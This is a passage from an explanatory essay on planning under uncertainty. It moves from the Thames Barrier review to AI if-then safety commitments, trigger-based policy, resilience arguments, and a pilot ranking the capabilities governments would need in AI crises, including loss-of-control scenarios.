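In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the Barrier where it stands or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept them all open, including a barrier further downstream and land for storing floodwater. The review also found that planning the work downstream will take 10 to 15 years, not the 5 assumed earlier, and that the expected loss of tidal habitat is about half the original estimate.

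This is good evidence that planners can change a plan without starting again, though the most expensive decisions are still to come. But the agency still makes forecasts. The sea at Southend rose by about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate it would rise by about another 30 cm by 2100, but the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a possible rise of up to 1.15 metres. The agency chose to plan for a range that includes the highest official projection. It also needs thirty years between choosing a barrier and having it work, so it can't wait until closures reach 50 a year. It has to predict decades ahead when they will, though adaptive planning makes that prediction easier to revise.

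### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted triggers of their own. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to put a particular safeguard in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must protect the model from theft and block such requests before releasing it. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. These commitments suit an agnostic because people can agree on what to do about a dangerous ability without agreeing on when it will appear, or whether it ever will.

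Developers acted on these commitments in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against use in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological weapons in July, when it released an agent that could carry out tasks on the web. Both companies treated their ignorance as a reason for more protection. But each judged its own tests, and neither had to give up a product.

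The commitments have been weaker where keeping them might mean falling behind rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy so that any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that others can verify. The paper adds that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. So the commitments have led companies to add safeguards to products they were going to release anyway, but the commitments are poor evidence that a company would stop.

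Governments could enforce the promises, but they would need people who can check a developer's tests and respond to what they find. California's reporting law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws rely on somebody in government who can contain a reported incident, trace its cause and repair the damage.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using measurements of AI progress as triggers for reassessing policy, but they are wary of letting any measurement set off a response automatically. If AI systems completed software projects lasting several weeks on their own, for example, or substantially automated more than half of AI research, officials would revisit any policy that assumed slow progress. Automatic responses are harder to design because people struggle to specify a threshold in advance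 and argue about its significance once a system has crossed it. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

That promise is more realistic, but also easier to keep without doing anything, so it helps only if officials have a response ready when they meet. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching the trigger to the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so test results showing what systems can do should trigger security measures. Actual job losses can trigger help for workers, but a government would have to set up the retraining and benefits years earlier, and sudden losses might still overwhelm them.

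### Preparing without a trigger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely less on detecting a dangerous model and more on limiting the harm any model can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue for resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They doubt that developers can make a model nobody can misuse, since a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters can stop many fraudulent messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. Controls on ordering DNA would likewise help against a would-be poisoner, whether that person used a textbook or a chatbot.

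They also want governments to hire more technical experts, collect reports of failures, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI. Software companies already run automatic tools to find weaknesses in their programs before criminals do, and better AI could make this easier. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI turned out disappointing. Sarma and colleagues describe similar investments as robust across scenarios, such as expertise in evaluating AI systems and forums for international coordination.

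Narayanan and Kapoor go further and oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands, arguing that this would create single points of failure and leave everyone else with less practice in defending themselves. This argument depends on a forecast. Wide access makes society more resilient if defenders usually adapt in time, but not if one attacker could do irreparable harm first, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Resilience is also little help against a disaster that leaves no one to recover. Better filters and more experts are therefore a robust option for almost anybody, while wide access is robust only for somebody who already thinks such disasters are very unlikely.

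### A pilot for governments

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country then faced a coronavirus that people could spread without symptoms, which it had not planned for. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should focus less on ranking threats and more on the capabilities they would need. In August 2026 they published a small pilot of this approach for AI.

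The team considered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, use of AI to concentrate power, use of AI in biological attacks, and use of AI in cyberattacks. It chose three yes-or-no questions for each class. For loss of control, these were whether many actors had the AI or only a few, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had been improving itself. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, so the team looked for eight scenarios per class, or 32 in all, but ended up with fewer than 30. It chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. When American planners drew up 15 national scenarios in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed their list of the country's needs.

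The team listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to cut off an AI system already in use, and managed to rate 13 of them. For each scenario, the raters judged how much the capability would help, whether anything could replace it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and what harm using it would do to others. They then applied five rules to set priorities.

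| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | helps at least partly, has no substitute, and the scenario threatens humanity's existence |

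Organising the government's response and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds, ministers could start work on both before agreeing how cautious to be. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which organising the government's response counted in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use counted in 32%, more than anything else.

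Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are illustrative. Team members did the rating, nobody rated any capability more than twice, and the team treats the specific ranking as tentative. The agreement between the rules is also less surprising than it looks, because four of the five depend on whether a capability helps at least partly, and they draw on the same few people's judgements. The remaining rule sets a higher bar for helping, and it is the only one that changes the order.

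A ranking of the capabilities may be of little use in some loss-of-control scenarios, where 12 of the 13 were indispensable and missing one would ruin the response. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them worked. A government that could afford just the top two on the list might gain almost nothing in those scenarios. The pilot's most useful suggestion is therefore that governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis now. Doing so costs little, and in past emergencies, including the financial crisis and covid, officials had to build their networks after the emergency had begun.

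### Who decides what is plausible?

All of these methods require somebody to choose which futures to include, which is a judgement about what is plausible. The town assumed that demand would be at most 1,000 MW. If it runs its simulations at equal intervals across that range, building 500 MW succeeds in 45% of them. If it raises the upper limit to 2,000 MW, the same plan succeeds in about 23%. The share of scenarios in which a plan works is not its chance of working. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. A team that weights its scenarios is making predictions again, but without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios determines how much each kind of future counts.

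People also have to decide what counts as failure. Sarma and colleagues treat American leadership in AI as something a robust government strategy should preserve. Someone who thinks the race for leadership is the main danger would count the same result as a failure. Running more simulations would not settle this disagreement.

Practitioners accept most of this and reply that their methods make such judgements visible. A forecaster who names one probability also has to decide what to leave out, but a critic of the town's plan can change the limit, rerun the simulations and see whether the advice changes. Lempert and colleagues would test each plan against several groups' values and look for one that all of them can accept. Mengesha and colleagues say that choosing scenarios from a fixed set of questions makes bias explicit, though it doesn't remove it. These replies are fair, but this openness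 helps most when critics have the time and the computers to run the tests themselves.

Abrupt change is harder to plan for. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Even if that took ten years, reviews held every five years, as on the Thames, would be fifty years' worth of progress apart. They note that at ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought America would have chosen a far riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

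Even steady growth can leave little warning. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of a certain length. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, developers have to start work when it reaches about 30% of the dangerous length. If it doubles every four months, they have to start at 12.5%, when the danger may still look remote. Sarma and colleagues therefore want officials to track several indicators continuously, since annual assessments could be too slow. They admit that if AI matches people at most economically valuable work within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some things, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand, which means acting before any signpost appears.

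Disputes over where a threshold lies can be as damaging as speed. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Players often cooperated and avoided it when they knew fairly precisely how much was enough, but cooperation usually collapsed when the threshold was much less certain. Rival AI companies know far less about where the danger begins than the players did. Mengesha and colleagues reply that governments can build most of the capabilities they need without settling where the threshold lies, but their method doesn't specify when to use those capabilities.

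Planners can't list a scenario nobody has imagined, but Lempert and colleagues answer that a plan doesn't need an exact match. With enough varied scenarios, one of them should come close enough to whatever happens. A hospital with its own generator is ready for a power cut whether the cause is a storm, a cyberattack or something no one has thought of. This works when a surprising cause has familiar effects, but a surprise can also disable the preparations. When an earthquake cut off the Fukushima nuclear plant from the grid in 2011, its emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami knocked out all but one of them. The plant's operator had imagined such a wave. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but it considered the figure too hypothetical to build for.
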